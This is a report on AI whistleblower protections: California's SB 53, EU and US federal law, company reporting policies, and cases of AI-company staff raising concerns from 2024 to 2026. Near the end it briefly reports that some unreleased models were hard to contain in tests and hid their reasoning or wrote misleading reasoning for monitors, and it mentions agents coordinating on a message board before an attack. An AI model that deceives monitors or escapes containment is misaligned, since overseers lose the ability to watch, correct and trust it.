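A company may conclude from the case that disclosing incidents gives prosecutors material to use against it, especially as California offers no leniency for voluntary disclosure. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that developers who volunteer information would face more scrutiny than those who do not. But much of the state's case concerns what OpenAI allegedly withheld, and outsiders were the first to make the German incident public. A court could preserve the incentive to disclose by treating incidents OpenAI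 promptly reported more leniently than any it concealed.

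## Legal protection and company policies for employees who report

Many laws forbid employers to punish people for reporting wrongdoing, but only if the report meets certain conditions, which make it a **protected disclosure**. Whether a report qualifies depends on whether the law covers the employee's job, the subject of the report and the person who will receive it. Employees also need to know what a court can do if the employer retaliates anyway.

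### California's SB 53

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to report critical safety incidents and also protects some employees who speak up. The widest protection goes to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that comes from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. "Catastrophic risk" has the same meaning here as in the rules for incident reports.

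An older section of California's Labor Code covers other employees, but only when they report violations of law. Under SB 53, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million now also breaks the law if it does not follow its own published safety framework or makes misleading statements about whether it does. Any of its employees can therefore report a breach of the framework to the government.

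It is unclear which employees SB 53 covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of models. A narrow reading might include only the team that studies catastrophic risks. The question will remain open until a court decides it, and an employee who wrongly assumes they are covered could lose their job. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The law also excludes contractors, although one who works full-time for a single company might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

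The threshold for danger is similarly unclear. The Institute points out that a literal reading of the 50-person threshold would exclude a risk of 49 deaths, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. The harm must also come from a single incident, so a model that endangered hundreds of people in separate accidents might not qualify. Covered employees need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, but they still have to estimate a death toll that experts could not agree on.

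Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not explicitly protect disclosure to the public, even in an emergency. It also does not protect a warning to the Office of Emergency Services, the state office that receives companies' incident reports, unless the warning concerns a violation of law.

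If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then loses unless it proves, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This rule matters because employers can nearly always offer another reason for the dismissal. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

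For a large company, the state's fine for retaliation is a smaller threat than a lawsuit by the employee. According to the Institute, the state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported data that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, so the maximum fine is less than the median engineer there earns in a week.

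### European and US federal law

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers far more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, job applicants, former employees, shareholders and volunteers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. The Institute considers protecting relatives important for AI because both spouses often work in the industry in the San Francisco area.

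The EU Whistleblower Directive covers reports about breaches of EU law, including conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules. The reporter needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, and can report to their employer or go straight to an authority. According to Ganz and Koch, the recipient must acknowledge the report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. The directive also protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. In court, the employer has to prove that it had a legitimate reason for its action against the reporter.

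The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Ganz and Koch describe it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI, though Ganz advised on its creation. It opened about eight months before the EU's whistleblower directive covered the AI Act, so anyone who used it early had to rely on anonymity or other laws for protection. An engineer in San Francisco can also use the channel, but the directive works through the national laws of EU countries and would probably do little to reverse a dismissal in California.

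The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" but protects only government employees. Laws for private-sector workers usually apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report fraud against the shareholders of public companies, and the Dodd-Frank Act protects those who report securities violations to the SEC. These laws could protect an employee who reports that an AI company misled investors about its safety tests, but not one who reports only that the tests were inadequate.

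Employees can also lose protection by reporting to the wrong recipient. In a 2018 case involving Digital Realty, the Supreme Court ruled that Dodd-Frank does not protect employees who report only inside their company. An employee who follows the usual advice and tells a manager first may have no claim under that act if the company fires them before they contact the SEC.

Sayidali and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. The damage was too small to count as catastrophic under SB 53. Even that law would have protected the employee only if they had reason to expect something much worse, or to believe that OpenAI was violating its own framework or another law.

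### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any violation of federal law related to AI, security weaknesses that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. It also applies well beyond frontier developers, according to OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*.

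Protected reports would include those made to regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress, and managers and colleagues with the power to address the problem. A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Successful whistleblowers would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation for legal costs. Companies could not use a contract to waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

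It matters whether "lost pay" includes equity, which makes up 44% to 57% of Anthropic engineers' pay by Ganz and Koch's figures. An engineer on the median salary who spent a year out of work would receive about $1.1 million if equity counted, but only about $480,000 to $620,000 if it did not. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably count equity, but they want the law to guarantee it.

A long wait is also dangerous for employees on employer-sponsored visas. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled foreign workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, far less than 180 days. Ganz and Koch propose letting such whistleblowers stay in the country temporarily. AIWI recommends adding temporary court orders against retaliation, which SB 53 already allows.

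The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. There is no public sign that the final bill will include them. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would protect employees and contractors only when they report violations of federal law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would not cover most safety warnings, because federal law contains few rules on frontier AI.

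Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would set up a federal regulator for advanced AI. One of these, the SAFE AI Act, would impose binding safety standards. If that act passed, skipping a required test would violate federal law, so even a whistleblower law that protects only reports of illegal conduct would cover an employee who reported it.

### A contractor reports a skipped test

Suppose a self-employed contractor tests models for a California developer with annual revenue of $300 million. In its published framework, the developer promised to test every new model for the ability to help make biological weapons before its staff start using it. It then gives one model to all its employees without running the test. Because the developer's revenue is below $500 million, SB 53 does not require it to follow its framework. SB 53 does forbid it to make false statements about how it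 manages catastrophic risk, but in this example the developer was sincere when it made the promise and has not repeated it since.

The contractor tells a government agency about the skipped test, and the developer cancels the contract.

| Law or bill | Covers the contractor? | Covers the skipped test? | Is the report protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Only if it creates a danger from a catastrophic risk | No |
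| California's general whistleblower law | No | No | No |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Yes, if the work is in New York | Only if it creates a substantial and specific danger | Possibly |
| EU directive and AI Act | Yes | Only if it breaches the Act or defeats its purpose | Possibly, but hard to enforce in California |
| Existing federal law | Sometimes | Only if it also involves other wrongdoing, such as misleading investors | Probably not |
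| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes | Only if the company failed to address a substantial and specific danger | Possibly |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes | No | No |

If the developer's revenue were $600 million, skipping the test would be unlawful in California. Any employee could then report it with legal protection, but the contractor still could not. This gap matters because companies often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in their models.

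The contractor may be unable to show the specific danger that even the broader laws require, because the skipped test would have established whether the model was dangerous. A company could argue that an untested model poses no known danger. The simplest solution would be to protect anyone who reports a departure from a published safety framework, even if they can't prove that it created a danger. Before SB 53 passed, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had suggested considering protection for good-faith reports that go beyond violations of law.

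The contractor would have less protection if a testing firm, rather than the developer, paid them, because the proposed federal act defines an employer as whoever pays the individual for the work. The act would stop the testing firm from dismissing the contractor, but might not stop the developer from cancelling the firm's contract. Ganz and Koch propose protecting organisations that evaluate AI as well as the people who work for them.

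### What company policies promise

A company can promise whistleblowers more protection than the law requires. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked leading developers about their whistleblowing policies. Four answered in detail. The Chinese company Z.ai declined, and the published answers include none from Meta.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
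|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | No | Yes, according to the company | No |
| Does it cover breaches of the company's safety framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it cover safety concerns that violate no policy? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it cover misleading statements about AI capabilities? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but with no specified technical protection |
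| Does it set out how to investigate claims of retaliation? | No | Yes | Yes | No |

All four companies said that the people who handle reports could investigate senior management without permission and hire outside experts. None said that its policy included specific remedies for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation, such as compensation or reinstatement. These are the companies' own descriptions of private policies, so outsiders cannot check them.

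xAI's answers changed within months. In July 2025 it had told the Future of Life Institute that investigations needed management's approval and that its policy did not allow anonymous reports. By late 2025 it had dropped the first restriction and allowed anonymity. But in July it had also said that its policy covered safety concerns, pressure to compromise safety standards and misleading statements about AI, whereas the later answers mentioned only violations of law. Either xAI narrowed its policy or it answered the same question differently, and since it had not published the policy, employees considering a job there could not tell which.

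OpenAI first published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after the controversy over its exit agreements, and replaced the three-page policy with a thirteen-page version in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) compares the two versions. The first covered contractors and allowed anonymous two-way communication, but it gave the legal department a large role. It also did not commit OpenAI to keeping whistleblowers informed or clearly specify which reports would lead to an independent investigation.

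The new version makes a compliance team responsible for coordinating reports. It creates a separate category for AI safety concerns, with a review that can involve technical experts and the board's safety committee. OpenAI promises to acknowledge reports within two business days and provide an update within 30. In cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, it will check on the employee 30 to 45 days after closing the case. AIWI found that the revision at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, although OpenAI said it had started the revision before receiving them.

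California's SB 53 requires large developers to send whistleblowers monthly updates and to share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any accused in the report. AIWI could not find these commitments in OpenAI's policy, though OpenAI may follow them in practice. The policy also has no explanation of how to appeal or whether employees could enforce its promises in court. The second omission is serious because most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, and their contracts often state that company policies create no legal rights.

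Anthropic has since published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In January 2026, AIWI still considered OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer, and listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having published none. Google DeepMind says it has a public policy, by which it means Google's code of conduct. The company also mentioned several internal whistleblowing policies, so the code apparently does not contain the whole procedure.

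No frontier developer appears to publish how many reports it receives or what happens to them. AIWI found no commitment in OpenAI's policy to measure how well its system works or to report on it to employees or the public. The quarterly reports that SB 53 requires go only to a company's own leaders. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. This summary will not include reports that stayed inside a company. The number of reports alone would be hard to interpret, as it is for hotlines in other industries.

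### Who receives the report

Each possible recipient of a report has some reason not to act. A manager may have approved the conduct or depend on the deadline that led to it. A human resources department may later have to help defend the dismissal of the employee who reported. As of July 2025, xAI's human resources department was in charge of the whistleblowing system and was the only internal recipient the company named.

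Company lawyers know the law and can often stop a breach quickly, but they represent the company. AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, which warns that these lawyers do not have to pass complaints on to the government. They may also claim that attorney–client privilege keeps the records of an investigation secret. The company could then withhold the best evidence from an employee who later sues for retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 requires a "reasonable" internal channel but does not specify whether the legal department can run it.

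Ganz and Koch recommend that the board govern the reporting channel because it can overrule executives. But directors may have approved the strategy that the employee is criticising, and they get most of their information about the company from its executives. SB 53 keeps a report out of an accused executive's quarterly briefing, but does not expressly stop another executive from telling them about it. To investigate properly, a board would need its own technical advisers.

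Government offices have no stake in the company's profits, but they may lack the power or knowledge to help. According to the Institute, California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger if no law has been broken, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its conduct. A regulator may also have political reasons to avoid a dispute with a large employer, or to start one. An outside hotline company keeps reports away from managers at first, but if the developer chooses and pays it, it has much the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat.

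AIWI suggests that reporting internally may be riskier than reporting externally, and cites research that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal law. That figure alone is weak evidence, because if 90% of whistleblowers report internally, they would account for about 90% of the cases even if everyone faced the same risk. AIWI's advice to consult an independent lawyer before reporting a serious concern is still sound, because much depends on who receives the report.

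Anonymity offers only partial protection when few people know about a breach. The Institute notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify who used its anonymous channel. The law also lets employees use the channel if they act in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their belief. An employee with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

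### The case for narrower protection

Protection for whistleblowers has met less resistance than most proposals to regulate AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that some prominent opponents of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, approved of SB 53. Industry groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the bill also contained many requirements besides whistleblower protection. Much of the published analysis of these laws comes from AIWI and people who work with it, who want broader protection, so the arguments for limits deserve particular attention.

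One concern is that reports could expose trade secrets. A report about a safety test may describe an unreleased model, and a dishonest employee could disguise a leak as a warning. The usual response is to limit who can receive the information. According to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, Grassley's bill would let employees share possible trade secrets with oversight bodies but not with the public. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives people immunity under trade-secret law when they confidentially tell the government about a suspected violation of law. That immunity would not help the contractor in the example, who knows that skipping the test was legal.

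Security is a stronger reason for caution. A report could explain how to get past a model's safeguards, and each additional recipient gives hackers another target. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public-records requests, and the attorney general must consider security before passing them on. But the Institute found no requirement that the state's channels guarantee confidentiality. Many reports can leave out dangerous details, since an employee can report a skipped test without describing how to build a weapon. Grassley's bill might also improve security by protecting people who point out that a model is easy to steal.

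Broader protection may also bring more unfounded reports, as it did in the Hamburg experiment. Limiting protection to safety staff should produce better-informed reports, which the Institute for Law & AI counts as an advantage of SB 53. But the people who notice a failure are not always on the safety team. For example, the person best placed to notice that Anthropic's classifiers were switched off might have been an engineer who maintained the contractor platforms.

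Requiring a reasonable belief filters out some weak reports without excluding whole groups of employees. Ganz and Koch would judge the belief by what a person with similar expertise would think, so a biosecurity researcher would have to meet a higher standard than an office manager. Sayidali and colleagues add that federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades, so courts would not have to interpret it from scratch. But courts have little experience applying it to AI, and agencies would still need technical staff to sort the reports.

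Employers may also worry, as some participants in Hamburg did, that a poor performer could file a report to avoid dismissal. Under SB 53, a company can still discipline a whistleblower for unrelated conduct, but it needs strong evidence that the conduct was the real reason. This rule would be harder on a small developer that keeps few records than on a company that documents performance problems as they arise.

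Even advocates of whistleblower protection disagree about whether it should cover disclosures to the public. Ganz and Koch note that international standards protect public disclosure when the danger is grave or urgent, but they do not recommend such protection in American law because it would be unprecedented. AIWI, which Koch runs, does recommend adding it to Grassley's bill, for cases where other channels have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. A public warning can permanently expose secrets. But if the authorities have ignored a report, an employee without this protection must either stay silent or risk the retaliation that the law was meant to prevent.

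## Employees who raised concerns at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Most of the employees at AI companies who became known for raising concerns between 2024 and 2026 did so before SB 53 took effect or in ways it does not protect. Many were warning about future harm rather than reporting a breach. Their cases show how companies responded and what employees lost by speaking up.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

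Until May 2024, OpenAI asked many departing employees to promise never to disparage it. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, risking vested equity (shares he had already earned) that made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection of 22 cases. He described his decision on the online forum LessWrong, and Vox later reported on the agreements.

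AIWI cites a LessWrong post that counted more than 500 former OpenAI employees under such agreements, only five of whom had publicly confirmed that the company had released them. OpenAI may have released others who saw no reason to announce it.

The agreements did not obviously break any promise OpenAI had made, but they could hide breaches of other promises. Outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who never criticised the company approved of its safety work or was protecting their savings. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, OpenAI said after Vox's report that it was removing some of the more onerous terms. Publicity led to this change within weeks, probably because the terms were in writing and hard to defend.

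In the same month, both leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on preventing disasters from advanced AI, left the company. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that OpenAI should devote much more effort to safety, security and monitoring, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was redistributing the work. It also said it would delay releases if its models needed more time to meet its safety standards. Outsiders had no rule for judging the company priorities that Leike criticised.

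### From an open letter to regulators

In the "right to warn" letter of June 2024, 13 signatories also warned about the risks of AI. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

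OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Platformer noted that the company also had a hotline for anonymous concerns. The hotline and the softer exit terms met some of the signatories' demands, but OpenAI did not promise to tolerate public disclosure as a last resort.

It is hard to tell how much the letter and Kokotajlo's refusal influenced the law. AIWI credits his case in its introduction with influencing SB 53 and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but describes the direct link as unknown in its summary of the case. The summary is more careful, since many others were also asking for such laws.

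In July 2024, whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements made employees give up their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal regulators. They alleged that this broke an SEC rule against obstructing such reports. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. In October 2024, it published its first policy on raising concerns. The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty.

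Nine former employees were later among more than 30 experts who urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in OpenAI's planned restructuring, Fortune reported. They argued that removing the company from its nonprofit's control would endanger its founding mission. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Other critics had made similar demands, so the decision cannot be credited to the former employees alone. The attorneys general had legal authority over the nonprofit, whereas no official in 2024 had clear authority over the dangers described in the "right to warn" letter.

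### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, found in late 2023 that the company's AI image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. He reported this to Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI because the tool used an OpenAI model. When OpenAI did not answer, he published an open letter on LinkedIn, but took it down after Microsoft's lawyers told him to. He wrote to US senators in January 2024, and to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board in March.

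Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it was safer, or at least to warn users and change the app's age rating. His report was partly about a breach, because he believed Microsoft was presenting the tool as suitable for everyone while knowing it was not. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns. According to AIWI, the company never took the tool off the market but has since updated some safety features. AIWI also credits Jones with prompting a public acknowledgement from OpenAI.

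Jones apparently kept his job. AIWI writes that one of the six whistleblowers it names still works for the company where they raised concerns, and the other five have left.

His report was also unusually easy to check, because anyone with the app could type in a prompt and see the result. Journalists and officials did not have to trust him, and he did not have to reveal a secret. An employee worried about an unreleased model has neither advantage.

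### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators more access to the company. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety staff. The alleged reason was that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

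The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. A week later they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and each explained on social media what the company had told them.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
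|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR during its investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still taking shape |
| Balesni | Testing models, and seeking commitments across companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He consulted his managers, removed sensitive details and never shared the company's intellectual property |
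| Wang | Co-leading work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI first said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported that, after they published their letter, the company said a "thorough investigation" had found that they violated clear policies. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

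OpenAI gave a little more detail to individual news organisations. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face attack. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the broadcaster all three had broken policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The statement to NPR suggests that contact with the evaluator was only part of the problem. That would be consistent with Korbak's account of what he heard, but not with his view that he had done nothing wrong.

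The researchers also denied two accusations that they said were circulating. The first was that they were the source of an article in The Information on 1 September, which described concerns that OpenAI's new Astra model was harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they were not the source and that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such models. The second concerned a shared memo meant for the board. They had heard rumours about this, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

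In their letter, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI agreed with these recommendations and said it was still committed to outside evaluators. One of its research leaders wrote in an internal memo, which OpenAI gave to NPR, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

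### Weighing the two accounts

The accounts conflict most clearly over the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the company was developing them as the investigation went along. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the relevant policy and its date, which should not require revealing what the researchers shared. By the end of October it had not publicly identified the information, the recipients or the rule. Employers often say little about dismissals to protect privacy or prepare for a lawsuit, but here the silence also leaves other employees unsure what is allowed.

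OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. This claim comes from a letter that 20 House Democrats sent OpenAI on 29 October, as described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). Disappearing messages could have helped conceal leaks, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. The setting would also have erased messages that might have cleared the researchers. It is unclear from the reports how OpenAI gained access to the phones.

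Even proof that the three broke a rule would not rule out retaliation. If 20 employees had shared similar details with outsiders and OpenAI had fired only the three who worked most closely with its critics, the rule would not explain why these three lost their jobs. If OpenAI had fired everyone who did the same thing, whatever their views, retaliation would be much less likely. The lawmakers asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. It would be just as useful to know how many people did similar things and kept their jobs.

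It is also unclear whether the three were whistleblowers. The House Democrats call them "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers' letter identifies no breach they reported before OpenAI fired them. It describes researchers who discussed safety with outsiders as part of their work. SB 53 would probably not protect such discussions, because private evaluators are not among the recipients it lists.

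Supporters of AI whistleblowers have gone further. In an opinion piece, Koch of AIWI and two co-authors argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. They point out that OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord on outside auditing only two days earlier. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but the piece does not distinguish between information the company has approved for release and information an employee chooses to share. A company can welcome auditors and still forbid employees to share information without approval. The criticism is fairer if OpenAI never told employees what they were allowed to share.

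OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024 with another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner. He says the company fired him for sharing a planning document with outside researchers, after he had criticised its security to board members. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* notes that the details came from Aschenbrenner. The two disputes give employees a reason to be careful with outsiders, though they do not prove a pattern.

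Wang warned that the firings signaled to remaining staff that they should expect the same, "without being told why", if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. Nobody has measured whether staff now report less. The firings could discourage reporting even if OpenAI was right, because employees who cannot see the evidence have to guess what conduct led to the firings. Evaluators depend on staff to explain what the records mean, so cautious employees could also make outside investigations less informative.

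### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The House Democrats' letter also says that months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the New York Times, which the letter cites, the executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time.

If this is accurate, the employees reported an existing weakness to people with the authority to fix it. Whether it was also a breach depends on what OpenAI had promised, and California alleges in its lawsuit that the company had promised robust monitoring. The account also bears on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. OpenAI says its leaders did not know about the agents' message board in May, but these warnings reached executives and were about monitoring in general.

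OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Representative Greg Casar on 31 August, and the lawmakers complained that its answer did not mention the warnings. The public learned of them only after the attack. In their letter, the lawmakers do not identify the employees or say what happened to them, and neither does Constantin.

### Resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that he thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (*AISN #81*, 2026). His warning was about the whole industry, and the Hugging Face attack had contributed to it, according to NPR.

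Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said he personally put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. He could say this publicly without resigning. But Anthropic's leaders were also warning about the speed of AI development, so the company's tolerance of his view does not show how it would treat an employee who exposed an embarrassing breach.

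David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). His complaint carries weight because his job involved describing OpenAI's safety work to the public. But a complaint about culture doesn't identify a broken commitment, so it gave regulators little to investigate. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) had already reported a wave of public departures from OpenAI and Anthropic in February.

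Employees who resign can no longer be fired, and they are more believable because someone who gives up a highly paid job over safety probably means what they say. Journalists also treat a senior departure as news. NPR reports that Coxon's resignation caught the attention of lawmakers, who might have ignored the same words in a memo.

However, people who resign lose access to the company's records and meetings, so their knowledge soon becomes out of date. They usually still have to keep its secrets, which pushes them towards general statements such as Robinson's. A resignation proves that someone was worried, but not that the company broke a rule. Even a justified resignation removes someone who might have noticed the next breach and objected to it or reported it. By August 2024, about half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024).

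### Anonymous accounts

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI anonymously told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted anyone could release them safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for monitors to read.

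Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

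None of this identifies a breach, since no company has promised that its employees will feel confident about its models. If a model escaped its restrictions in one of the incidents behind these accounts, that might breach a safety framework or be an event the company must report, but the article does not give enough detail to check. Both companies' leaders had already spoken publicly about similar risks, so the main news was how many employees shared their fears.

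Anonymity lets employees keep their jobs and their access, so they can report again when something changes. It also encourages people who would never resign to speak. A journalist who knows their identities can confirm where they work and compare their stories, but readers cannot. Mills's two dozen sources included people outside the companies, and readers cannot tell how many had seen the models themselves and how many were repeating what colleagues had told them. The companies also cannot ask an unknown source for the details needed to fix a problem.

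Anonymity can also fail. AIWI describes reports from February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents, and used it to compare leaked news articles with internal material and work out who had seen that material. Suppose an article contains facts from two documents, one open to 200 employees and the other to 150. If only six employees could open both, the list of likely sources shrinks to six. Careful sources therefore leave out details, which makes their reports harder to verify.

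Some anonymous reports have described conduct much closer to a breach. In April 2025, insiders said OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. That would be a breach if OpenAI had committed to testing the final version. More than 30 current and former xAI workers described sexual images of children that users had asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to produce. According to AIWI, xAI sent no reports in 2024 to the US clearing house for such material. The company may have broken the law if it knew of such images that year and did not report them, but the lack of reports does not prove that it knew.

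Anonymous disclosure can also have large effects. After a journalist revealed that an internal Meta document allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation. The document was strong evidence on its own, so the leaker's identity mattered little.

### Do external reports follow failed internal ones?

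AIWI reports that all six whistleblowers it names tried internal channels before going outside the company, and that some change at the company followed. These cases are weak evidence for the common view that employees go public only when their employer ignores them.

AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, six named and 16 anonymous. It used public sources and asked the named individuals for comments, though not all replied. It did not ask the companies to check the cases, so they had no chance to say if they believed they had dealt with a complaint. AIWI wants the collection to help insiders decide whether to speak up, which may favour cases where doing so achieved something.

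Like Beri and Baker's sample, the collection leaves out problems that companies fixed quietly, so it cannot show how often internal reporting works. Suppose 100 employees each report a problem internally, the company fixes 90 of the problems, and the other ten employees go to the press. Every external report then follows a failed internal one. That would also be true if the company had fixed only ten problems and the other 90 employees had gone to the press.

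AIWI also has only six cases, so even if it had picked them at random, up to about 39% of all external whistleblowers could plausibly have skipped the internal channel. In Beri and Baker's larger sample, only half had first raised their concerns inside the organisation. Four of AIWI's six cases also fall outside the events of 2024 to 2026, including Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook and Lukasz Krupski's about Tesla.

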